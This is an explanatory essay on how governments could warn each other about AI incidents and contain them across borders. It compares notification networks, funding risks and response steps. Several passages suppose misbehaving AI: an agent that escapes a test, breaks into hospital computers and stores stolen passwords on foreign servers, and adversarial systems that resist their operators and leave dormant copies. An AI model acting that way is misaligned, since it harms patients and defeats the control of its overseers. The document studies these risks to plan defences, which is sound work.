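Government institutes that test AI models formed a network in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China and Russia were not members. The network was first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026, in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*).

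The network's members test the same model together and compare results. In July 2025 they reported on a joint test of AI agents that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, in several languages. Joint testing makes a later warning easier to believe, because experts in Tokyo and London who have run the same test know what a score means. But the network's published work is about measurement methods, and the network has not announced any procedure for emergency notices.

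National cyber emergency teams already send such notices every day. Many of them, along with teams from companies, belong to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a non-profit based in the United States. FIRST maintains a simple labelling system, the Traffic Light Protocol, that tells recipients how far they may pass a message on:

- red, for the named recipients only
- amber, for people in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need to know
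- green, for the wider security community
- clear, for anyone

Warnings about AI could already use these labels. For example, a team could label a runaway agent's network addresses green, so that defenders everywhere could block them, and label the victim's name red.

China's national team, CNCERT, belongs to FIRST. FIRST suspended Russian teams in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, and they remain outside it. It had also suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of American export controls. A technical network can therefore lose members over a political dispute, especially if one country's law governs it.

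APCERT, the association of computer emergency response teams in Asia and the Pacific, is less exposed to American law. Its members include China's team, CNCERT, and teams from Japan, South Korea, India and elsewhere, and they hold a joint drill every year. When direct contacts have failed, Japan's team could pass an American warning to China if the sender allowed it.

The UN directory of cyber contact points, open since 2024, has the widest potential reach. Each state can name a diplomatic and a technical contact, and more than 100 have done so. UN staff send test messages every six months to check that the contacts answer. The tsunami centre in Hawaii lacked such a list in 2004. The directory covers cyber incidents in general, so a state could use it for an attack by an AI agent, but the technical contact may know little about AI. Responding to a biological weapon would require a different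 expert.

The three large powers have different positions in each body:

| Body | Main job | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Assessment | Did not endorse the 2026 edition | Takes part | Absent |
| UN scientific panel | Assessment | Voted against the members, though Americans serve | Has members | Has a member |
| Institute network | Comparing tests | Member | Absent | Absent |
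| FIRST | Notification | Has many teams | National team belongs | Teams suspended in 2022 |
| APCERT | Notification and drills | Not a full member | National team belongs | Absent |
| UN directory | Finding the right contact | Supported its creation | Supported its creation | Supported its creation |

The United States and China both belong to every notification network except APCERT, but they do not both belong to the network whose members know the most about testing AI. Their emergency teams can reach each other but may not understand a message about a frontier model, and the people who would understand it have no shared network.

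### What China's organisation would add

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries, including China, signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it, according to Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh. The organization's stated purposes include the "beneficial, safe and fair" development of AI.

The organisation could give countries outside the institute network a permanent secretariat, training and perhaps access to Chinese testing tools. Early warning may become one of its tasks, but this isn't settled. The chair's statement from a conference held at the same time called for technical monitoring, early warning of risks, emergency response and international crisis-management mechanisms. But the statement isn't binding, and the signatories could easily spend the first years on training and infrastructure.

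The United States is unlikely to join, given its objections to global AI governance. That would leave the organisation without the country whose companies build many of the most capable models. The organisation could still be useful to the United States if it collected incident reports from its members and passed them to FIRST or the UN directory. It would do harm if members stopped using the existing networks and sent their warnings only to the organisation in Shanghai.

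### How 24 countries prepare to warn each other

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also measured how ready countries are to send warnings across borders. Their study, for the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-based organisation, looks for public evidence that a country has taken part in four things: an emergency network, an information-sharing arrangement that explicitly covers AI, a joint AI safety notice with foreign institutions, and a multinational exercise with an AI scenario. The answers put the country in one of five tiers:

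| Tier | What the country needs |
|---|---|
| S | A sharing arrangement, joint notices and exercises |
| A | Exercises, plus either a sharing arrangement or joint notices |
| B | At least one of the three |
| C | Only membership of an emergency network |
| D | None of these |

Only 7 of the 24 countries reached tier S or A, which the study treats as having "relatively stable arrangements". By comparison, 16 reached those tiers for spotting and monitoring risks, 14 for taking part in international bodies, and only 6 for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. More countries had relatively stable arrangements for monitoring risks and taking part in international bodies than for sharing warnings with each other.

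The tiers rightly give exercises a lot of weight, because a contact list that nobody has tested may not work. But the tiers can understate what a country could do. The study counts only arrangements that mention AI, even though a general cyber agreement would cover many attacks by AI agents. It also counts a missing public record as a "no", which penalises secretive governments.

The study does not measure how fast a country warns others, or whether it would warn a rival. A country could reach tier S by holding exercises only with its allies. The US-China incident channel was not counted because it came after the data cutoff of 31 August 2026. Even if it had counted as a sharing arrangement, it would have earned each country only a B until the two held an exercise or worked with someone else. The sample does not include Russia.

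The paper recommends connecting incident databases, naming specialist contacts, and agreeing on deadlines and criteria for escalation. It cites a WHO exercise in April 2026 in which several countries practised sharing information and moving staff during a simulated outbreak. An AI version could start with a fictional agent in a fictional power company.

### Who could examine Claude Mythos Preview

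A warning can be more useful to some recipients than to others. After Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the public knew that the model could find unknown software flaws, but few could find out which of their own systems were at risk.

The British government knew more about the model than any other government outside the United States, because AISI tested it before deployment. The first partners in Project Glasswing, who could run the model on their own code, were mostly large American companies, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Even after the project spread to 15 countries, at least 178 of the UN's 193 members, including China, had no organisation in it.

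Access would not have helped every government equally. The UN panel's preliminary report found that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable models, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. A ministry without specialists would have had no one to use a very good hacking tool.

The risk of a leak grows with every new user, which gave Anthropic a serious reason to limit access. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation has a 0.1% chance of leaking the tool in a given month, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 14% a month with Glasswing's 150 organisations and about 63% with 1,000.

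The benefits also spread beyond the partners. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a hospital in Ghana gets the same update as a bank in New York. The project did not help software that nobody in it used, which probably included many Chinese products and systems built for a single government. A published fix can also show attackers where the flaw was, so organisations that are slow to install updates may be in more danger until they do.

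The restriction probably gave defenders only a few months to prepare, given the release of GPT-5.5 and the usual lag of open-weight models. Those outside Glasswing had to do so without the tool that would have shown them what to fix.

Besides reviving the US-China talks, the exclusion gave other countries a reason to want their own models, so that they would not depend on an American company's choice of partners.

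A better arrangement would be for a trusted institute to run the model on software that other countries submitted and send each owner a list of flaws. An institute in Singapore might be acceptable to more governments than one in Britain. Some countries, almost certainly including China, would still refuse to hand over sensitive code. The others would get specific warnings without increasing the number of people who hold the model.

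### When one government pays

A warning system can also fail because its funder stops paying for it. The United States set up the famine warning network FEWS NET in 1985, after the famine in Ethiopia. Its analysts combined data on rainfall, crops, food prices and conflict to forecast hunger months ahead. In January 2025 the Trump administration froze foreign aid, and the network's staff had to stop work. Its website also went offline, so other agencies lost easy access to both old data and new forecasts.

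Some of the work resumed later that year. A UN-backed system for classifying food crises, funded by several donors, kept running in the meantime, but it had relied on FEWS NET for some of its evidence. A second organisation is only a partial backup if it gets its data from the first.

The CVE catalogue gives each publicly known software flaw its own number, so that security teams in different countries know they are discussing the same flaw. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs it with US government money. On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that its contract would expire the next day. The government extended the contract at the last moment, for 11 months.

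The scare led to some useful diversification. Members of the catalogue's board announced a foundation to make the catalogue independent of a single government, and the EU opened its own vulnerability database the following month. But if several catalogues give the same flaw different numbers, someone has to match the entries, as with the overlapping lists of AI incidents.

AI warning has similar weak points. The UK government funds AISI, which produces much of the best public evidence on AI hacking, and CAISI depends just as heavily on the US government.

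If a sole funder has a 10% chance of withdrawing in any year, the chance that it withdraws within five years is about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). With three independent funders, each able to cover the basic costs alone, the chance that all three withdraw in the same year is 0.1%. Real funders are less independent than this, since a recession or a political trend can affect all of them, but several modest funders are safer than one generous one, and safer still if they pay a few years in advance. Keeping copies of the data in other countries costs little and would have prevented part of the FEWS NET loss.

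### A universal body, a club or linked hubs

Governments could share AI warnings through a body open to every state, a small group of trusted countries, or regional centres that pass messages to each other.

A body that includes every state has the best coverage but the hardest time reaching agreement. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, as saying that consensus among its 193 members was "almost impossible". Agreement is slow, but once governments have settled on a format and a contact list, they can send a notice in minutes, as they can under the nuclear accident convention. States will still put little sensitive information in a message that 192 others can read.

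A small group of states is faster to set up and its members can share more, but its coverage is limited. The institute network already has the expertise. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to the UN panel's figures in The National. A group without China can therefore cover at most 85% of that power, and one without the United States at most 25%. These shares are a crude guide to where dangerous models will appear and an even worse guide to where the victims will live. Most victims will probably live outside any such group.

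Linked regional hubs need far fewer lines than direct connections between countries, but a region loses contact if its hub fails. Connecting every pair of the UN's 193 members would take 18,528 lines. If each country instead connected to one of six regional hubs, and the hubs were all connected to each other, 208 would be enough. Connecting every country to two hubs would give each message a second route and raise the total to 401 lines, which is still manageable.

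| | Universal body | Small club | Linked regional hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow to agree, fast once the format exists | Fast | Fairly fast, with some delay at each hub |
| Trust | Low for sensitive details | High among members, low outside | Depends on the region |
| Coverage | Almost every state | Few states, perhaps most frontier developers | Wide, if poorer regions get funding |
| If a major power leaves | Loses money and evidence, but the others can still talk | May lose most of its purpose | Neighbours can still pass on technical notices |

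The third option looks best for fast notification, mainly because parts of it already exist. APCERT covers much of Asia and the Pacific, the EU has its own network of emergency teams, and other regional groups serve Africa and Muslim-majority countries. These groups would need staff who understand AI and a rule on when to forward a notice. The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026), a summary of a London meeting of 140 leaders and experts, similarly favours strengthening existing forums over relying mainly on new institutions, and suggests that middle powers can help connect regions.

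Hubs only pass on what someone chooses to send, and they have no power to inspect a laboratory or call governments together when a test shows that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. The 22 countries behind the Finnish and Norwegian declaration of September 2026 want to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states at that point, according to dpa-AFX. No existing network does all of this. But such an institution would need the United States or China to submit to it, and neither has signed up. By contrast, an emergency team in Nairobi could add an AI specialist to its contact list this month.

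## Containing an AI incident across borders

In March and April 2017, the digital agency of England's National Health Service told hospitals to install a fix for a serious flaw in Windows. Many had not done so by 12 May, when the WannaCry worm (a program that copies itself between computers) used the flaw to lock machines around the world. It disrupted about a third of England's health trusts. The National Audit Office later found that the health ministry had a plan for such an attack but had never tested it with local organisations, so at first nobody was sure who should lead the response.

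An official source had warned hospitals weeks ahead and given clear instructions, but many hospitals did not find the staff and time to follow them.

### From a warning to a decision

Responders to an AI incident could easily repeat this. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a closed-door discussion among 36 experts from 12 countries in London in December 2025. The experts worried that the capacity to respond exists "on paper only". Organisations have plans, but staff may never have practised them, and nobody may have worked out which teams depend on each other. The summary collects ideas with notable support in the room and is not a survey. But Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also found clear gaps in emergency response and in learning from past incidents.

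Officials are also tempted to wait for more evidence, even while an incident spreads. Shutting down a popular AI service costs its owner money and takes a tool away from its customers, and an official who orders a shutdown over a false alarm will get the blame.

Governments and companies can make much of this decision in advance. They can agree on a trigger, for example that a cloud provider suspends an agent's accounts if the developer can't confirm within an hour that it has stopped the agent. Officials then only have to check whether the hour has passed without confirmation. Governments and companies can also name who may give the order, and a deputy in case that person can't be reached. A written plan can set out who phones whom, in what order, and what each of them does next.

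The London think tank Chatham House recommends emergency powers that take effect automatically under predefined conditions. These powers would let a government demand data from companies quickly, impose temporary restrictions and open international channels, with courts and disclosure rules to prevent misuse. Chatham House also recommends drafting international agreements before anyone is ready to sign them. A US-led proposal to phase down a group of powerful greenhouse gases was ready years before governments adopted it as the Kigali Amendment in 2016. The United States and China could likewise draft a page on how each would handle a request to cut off a server, and keep it until they need it.

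Automatic triggers will sometimes go off by mistake, so they are best for measures that people can undo within minutes, such as suspending an account. Cutting off a hospital network should require a person's decision.

### Eight steps and who can take them

A full response has roughly eight steps, and no single organisation can take them all.

| Step | Who has the power | What changes with an open-weight model |
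|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm that something is wrong | The victim, its network operator or its security firm | Little |
| 2. Identify the AI system | The developer, by matching the victim's evidence with its own logs | The developer has no logs. Investigators need the server that ran the copy |
| 3. Stop it at the source | The developer or the company running the agent | The developer can't stop it. Only the person running the copy can |
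| 4. Cut access and computing power | Cloud providers and network operators, sometimes on a government's order | This works on rented servers. The user can start another copy elsewhere |
| 5. Patch the targets | Software makers write the fix and victims install it | Patching matters more, because other people can repeat the attack |
| 6. Tell the public | Governments, victims and the developer | The warning has to cover future attacks as well |
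| 7. Restore systems | Victims, with help from their suppliers | Attackers may return with the same model |
| 8. Review what happened | Governments, companies and ideally an independent board | Developers can improve the next model but not the copies already downloaded |

Stopping a closed model at the source is usually the easiest step, if the developer knows which agent to stop. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh list human takeover, reduced functions and a return to an earlier version as alternatives to switching everything off. Somebody should copy the logs before shutting down a server, because the later steps depend on that evidence.

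Responders can also restore systems too early. Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes containing an AI system from removing the threat it poses in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. If responders lift the restrictions while the threat remains, they undo the containment. A system that actively resists might leave dormant copies on other devices, so hospitals that reconnect on the day the attacks stop may have to disconnect again a week later.

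Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental loss of control, such as many agents interacting faster than people can follow, from an adversarial AI that works against its operators. For accidents, he recommends circuit-breakers, automatic cut-offs that people can quickly reset, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market crashes. For an adversarial AI, he recommends measures that governments step up deliberately and keep in place until they verify that the threat is gone.

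Containment measures range from isolating a few machines to shutting down national networks and even the power supply. The most extreme could kill many people, for instance by cutting off life support. Gruetzemacher therefore wants more robust supplies of food, medicine and power, so that a government could use such measures with less harm if it had to. He considers only catastrophes in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and nobody has yet faced one. His framework also leaves out detection and verification, although responders would need both to tell an accident from resistance in the first hours. They can start with reversible measures in either case.

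### Finders, coordinators and defenders

A response can begin before an incident, when somebody discovers that a model can do something dangerous. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes an American scheme for passing on such discoveries, loosely based on how security researchers report software flaws. It has three roles:

- A finder, such as a company's own testers or an outside researcher, reports evidence of the capability.
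- A coordinator, which would be an office in the US government, sorts the reports and passes on the important ones.
- Defenders, such as government agencies and affected companies, prepare before the information becomes public.

In one scenario in *Coordinated Disclosure*, testers find that an unreleased model is good at breaking into critical infrastructure. The coordinator alerts the responsible agencies, which work with the developer to find weak points using the model and fix them before it is released. In another, an improvement makes an open-source biological design tool much better at designing pathogens. The government can't withdraw the tool, so it tracks progress in the field and gradually develops countermeasures.

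Governments can judge an incident's impact and secure weak points, and AI companies can restrict the model. Companies that rent out computing power can add security, keep records of use and cut off customers who break the rules. The scheme assumes that good capability tests exist, which is optimistic given how quickly tests become outdated as models improve.

In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) extends the scheme to models that companies use internally. He starts from the premise that discovering a risk is different from acting on it. He assigns reports to four groups of defenders, one each for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and the theft or sabotage of models. Each group commits beforehand to a playbook, with steps such as isolating a network, withdrawing access and taking extreme cases to the US National Security Council. The groups are independent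 of the laboratories that send them reports.

Mehta also wants safeguards to tighten automatically as models become riskier, much as banks must hold more capital against riskier loans. One of his measures estimates how far the damage could spread if a model misbehaved:

**compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach**

Autonomy and reach range from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems in the industry. For example, a model with a training compute of 100 units, an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.05 has a score of 4. If the company connects it to ten times as many systems, its reach rises to 0.5 and its score to 40 without any retraining. Mehta sets a minimum reach for very capable models because a perfectly isolated one would otherwise score zero.

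Two other measures adjust the safeguards. One counts hours of expert testing, with an hour of full access to the model's internals counting five times as much as an hour of ordinary user access. The other tests whether the model's safety behaviour holds up under pressure. The weights are placeholders, and Mehta acknowledges that the numbers could give false assurance. A central bank can also lend to a failing bank, but nobody could do anything comparable once a misaligned AI system had spread.

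The playbooks seem more useful than the scores for now, because a defender can rehearse isolating a network without knowing whether a model's reach is 0.05 or 0.1. But the playbooks still lack a legal basis. Mehta suggests that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau receive the reports and CAISI assess them, but neither can compel companies to submit any, so he proposes a voluntary pilot. He also warns that a government could misuse the coordinator to spy on laboratories or punish companies it dislikes, and he proposes legal limits on how the data may be used.

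The scheme suits rivals because it doesn't need a world regulator. National supervisors apply international banking rules, and national coordinators could do the same for AI. If Beijing and Washington each had a coordinator, the incident channel would only have to connect those two.

### Preparedness in China, the United States and Europe

China has the clearest official commitment to preparing for AI emergencies. In February 2025, the government included AI security in its National Emergency Response Plan, and in April Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China needed early warning and emergency response systems for AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes how this fits the country's emergency law, which divides the work into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery. China has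 used the same system for natural disasters and epidemics, so many officials already know their roles.

In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI. The guidelines cover ten types of security incident and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic monitoring of model inputs and outputs. However, Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes. They want regulators to make frontier developers test for catastrophic risks and commit in advance to safeguards at set thresholds. These requirements would strengthen prevention and monitoring more than response, and would not settle which of the many Chinese agencies involved in AI should call Washington.

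The United States has experienced cyber responders but weaker arrangements for using what companies know. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, describes how a law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats lapsed that September. Congress revived it in November, but only temporarily. A company's lawyers may hesitate to send logs to the government if the protection could expire again in a few months.

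In early 2025 the United States also lost its main body for reviewing serious cyber incidents, when the Trump administration dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board had investigated a 2023 breach in which Chinese state-backed hackers got into US government email through Microsoft's cloud. It blamed a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft, which had also published a mistaken explanation of how the hackers got in. The board completed only three major investigations and had no power to demand documents. Egan and colleagues propose a full-time AI review board that could compel companies to hand over evidence.

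Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require developers of general-purpose models to restrict, withdraw or recall them, and to fine developers that refuse. A network of national authorities coordinates Europe's response to large cyber crises, and a reserve of private security firms can help countries that ask. These arrangements would cover many attacks by AI agents, but withdrawing a product is a slow legal process.

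### What the exercises found

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, ran two exercises on AI incidents in 2024. Participants in the first included the FBI, the National Security Agency, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir, with observers from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. According to Egan and colleagues, the exercises informed CISA's January 2025 playbook on how companies can voluntarily share information about attacks on AI systems. The observers all came from close American allies, so the exercises did not test communication with a rival.

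The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) ran an exercise on military AI that reached a wider range of countries. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* reports on five regional meetings held in 2025 in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York. Government delegations took part, along with selected people from industry, universities and civil society.

In the first half of the exercise, participants played officials in a fictional, escalating conflict. They had two months to buy three military AI systems: one for electronic warfare, a swarm of surveillance drones, and software to advise commanders. They voted on which of ten safeguards mattered most for each system. In the second half, they reviewed what had gone wrong after the use of an AI system that at first worked as intended but still had unintended effects, and then malfunctioned. The European and North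 American meeting ran out of time and skipped this half.

Participants wanted to suspend the system immediately, have a designated team investigate it and any outside interference, and tell neighbouring states and allies what had happened. They were less sure who should lead a joint investigation or pay for the damage. Buyers in poorer countries could have no practical way to hold a foreign supplier responsible.

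In the votes in the first half, many participants wanted to take over all maintenance from the supplier, but most of them also said their countries lacked the skills to do it. Few voted for a back door through which the supplier could monitor the system for new weaknesses, which makes sense because giving a foreign supplier access to a weapon is a security risk. But these choices could make a malfunction hard to contain, because the army might not understand its own system and the supplier might have no access to it.

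The exercise did not measure how quickly anyone could act, and its votes show the participants' priorities rather than official positions. Mehta proposes exercises that would measure how long responders take to assess a report, how long an intruder stays inside a system, and how many defenders carry out the recommended fixes. A country could use those numbers to see whether it had improved since its last exercise.

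### One incident, three outcomes

This scenario and all its numbers are illustrative. A company in country A runs an AI agent that escapes from a test. The agent gets into hospital computers in country B and uses rented servers in country C to store stolen passwords and send instructions. It starts with 100 hospital machines, and the number doubles every six hours:

**compromised machines after t hours = 100 × 2^(t ÷ 6)**

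That makes 1,600 machines after one day and 409,600 after three. The software on the servers in C can keep running without the agent, so the spread ends only when both the company stops the agent and someone shuts down the servers, or when B's hospitals disconnect from outside networks.

With joint action, the company finds the agent within hours, and its government sends B and C the addresses the agent used. The company stops the agent, and C's cloud provider shuts down the servers by hour 12. The hospitals block a few addresses and keep treating patients.

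If the countries notify each other but act separately, A tells the others about the incident but withholds the addresses for fear of revealing too much about the agent. Officials in C want their own evidence before they interfere with a customer's servers. The hospitals in B can't tell the intruder's traffic from their own, so after a day they disconnect completely and cancel operations.

If the company stops its agent but tells nobody, the servers in country C keep working. The hospitals first suspect an ordinary fault, then criminals, and take three days to disconnect.

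If technicians can clean 1,000 machines a day, the results are:

| | Spread ends after | Compromised machines | Time to clean them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint action | 12 hours | 400 | Less than half a day |
| Notification, separate action | 24 hours | 1,600 | Less than 2 days |
| Silence | 72 hours | 409,600 | About 410 days |

Real outbreaks slow down as they run out of vulnerable machines, so the last figure is probably too high. In the example, a bare notification cuts the number of compromised machines by a factor of 256, and full cooperation cuts it by another factor of four. This favours a modest channel between rivals, although the benefit of notification also depends on how slowly the hospitals would notice the problem by themselves. If they detected it through their own monitoring and disconnected after 30 hours, 3,200 machines would be compromised without notification, only twice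 as many as with it. A country that can't rely on its neighbours' warnings therefore gains a lot from monitoring its own networks.

Speed also limits what governments can do. If the number of machines the agent controls doubled every three hours instead of six, it would reach 1,600 by hour 12, even under joint action. Governments can't notify each other fast enough to keep up with that for long, so containment would depend mostly on automatic blocks inside the hospitals.

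If the agent ran on a downloaded open-weight model, the company in A could not switch it off. Joint action could still work as long as every copy ran on servers that C's providers could shut down. Once someone had put copies in five countries, all five would have to act, or B's hospitals would have to protect themselves.

### What needs a rival's consent

If A is the United States and C is China, or the other way round, many useful measures still need no agreement between them.

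| Measure | Does the other government have to agree? |
|---|---|
| Stop a company's own agent or suspend its users' accounts | No |
| Patch, monitor or disconnect domestic networks | No |
| Stop domestic cloud providers from serving a suspicious foreign customer | No |
| Publish a warning and a fix | No |
| Shut down a server in the rival's territory | Usually, unless the provider there acts voluntarily and local law allows it |
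| Get logs from that server | Usually, with the same exception |
| Delete software from computers in the rival's territory | Yes, in almost every case |
| Investigate together | Yes |

The measures that need consent mostly deal with the part of the incident that is abroad, where the agent's tools and the evidence are. Without these measures, a country can protect itself but may never learn what happened.

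People outside government can sometimes help contain an incident across borders without entering anyone's computers. The WannaCry ransomware checked whether a certain web address existed before it locked a machine, and stopped if it did. Within hours of the outbreak, a British researcher noticed the address and registered it, which stopped most of the spread worldwide. An AI agent is unlikely to have such a weakness, but its accounts, servers and payment methods may all come from companies that can cut them off.

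### What partial coalitions have achieved

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers. Each day the infected machines generated a list of 250 web addresses and checked them for instructions. Microsoft, security firms, researchers and internet registries formed the Conficker Working Group, and China's national domain registry joined it. The group aimed to register or block the addresses before the worm's creators could use them.

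The malware's authors then released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day across more than 100 national and other domains. The group got most of the registries involved to help. Its own *Lessons Learned* report listed keeping the malware's authors from taking control of the infected machines as the group's main success, and failing to clean those machines as its main shortcoming. The malware's authors partly bypassed the blocks by letting infected computers contact each other directly, and in April 2009 they used this route to install more malicious software on some of them.

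A voluntary coalition interfered with a worm's communications around the world without a treaty. Removing the worm depended on the owners of millions of computers, many of whom didn't know their machines were infected. An AI agent that left software on hospital computers could create the same cleanup problem, which could last long after the developer had stopped the agent.

Police coalitions have gone further against botnets, which are networks of infected computers under one group's control. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries, including the United States, Germany and Ukraine, seized the servers behind Emotet. German police prepared an update that later removed it from infected machines, but Emotet was back by November. In August 2023, an FBI-led operation took over Qakbot, found more than 700,000 infected computers and sent them a program to uninstall it. The people behind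 Qakbot were distributing new versions by December.

Neither China nor Russia took part in these two operations, which did not stop the criminals permanently. Each operation gave victims some months of relief, which is useful if they patch their systems in that time. Criminals using an open-weight model can also rebuild after a takedown. Containment could last longer after an accident like the attack on Hugging Face, because the developer does not want its agents to resume the attack.

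### Sovereignty and the appearance of an attack

Governments may object that containing an AI incident on computers in another country violates that country's sovereignty, and the law is unsettled. Britain said in 2018 that it saw no separate rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace, while France said in 2019 that unauthorised access to French systems could break international law. China also takes a broad view of cyber sovereignty. International law sometimes excuses an otherwise unlawful act as a necessity, but only if nothing else would protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. A state whose hospitals could protect themselves by disconnecting would therefore struggle to justify breaking into servers in another country.

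Gruetzemacher warns that an AI system entrenched around the world would force governments either to coordinate or to violate each other's sovereignty, so they have reason to arrange consent early. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the 1986 convention on assistance after a nuclear accident, which leaves the country that asks for help in charge of the work on its territory. Foreign AI specialists could help on the same terms.

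The clean-up of PlugX, a malicious program, shows how this might work with software. The French security company Sekoia took control of an address from which many infected computers received commands. It could have sent a removal command to all of them, but it worked with French authorities on a procedure that let each government decide about the computers in its own country. In the United States, the FBI got court warrants and removed PlugX from about 4,200 machines. US officials blamed hackers backed by the Chinese government for the version involved, and the clean-up went ahead without China's help.

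Consent also makes containment less likely to look like an attack. If an American agency enters a Chinese hospital's network to delete what an American AI agent left behind, the hospital sees a second American intruder. The Americans could instead send the removal program to Chinese engineers to inspect and run themselves. This takes longer, and in the scenario the damage doubles every six hours. But the Chinese side can block addresses while it inspects the program, so the delay should mainly affect the clean-up.

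If a government refused to act in an emergency and its inaction endangered everyone else, other governments would probably act without its consent, whatever agreements they had signed. They would still be safer if they kept their action narrow and announced it through the incident channel first, because an unexplained intrusion during a crisis could bring retaliation.

### Does preparing for failure encourage it?

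A company that expects the government to deal with the harm it causes may spend less on safety. The experts in The Future Society's discussion disagreed about whether developers should have to prepare for plausible incidents before releasing a model. Some favored this because certain harms can't be undone. Others thought such requirements speculative and burdensome, and preferred to build up responses from evidence of real incidents.

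The Future Society recommends that, before deploying high-risk systems, developers show they can respond to incidents. This partly answers the objection, because a company that has to demonstrate how it would stop its agent may discover that it can't. Governments could also charge developers for containment, as some already charge polluters for cleaning up a spill. Developers would then still have an incentive to prevent incidents, and the public emergency team could still start work immediately.

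In the hospital scenario, prevention and response are partly interchangeable. Responding six hours sooner halves the expected number of compromised machines, and so does a safeguard that halves the chance of an escape. But responders can't take back instructions for a weapon once a user has them, or a stolen model once the thief has copied it. Gruetzemacher makes the same point about permanently losing control of an AI system, when a response plan would be useless and only earlier precautions could help. For those dangers, spending money on a faster response can't replace keeping the model secure or not building it yet.
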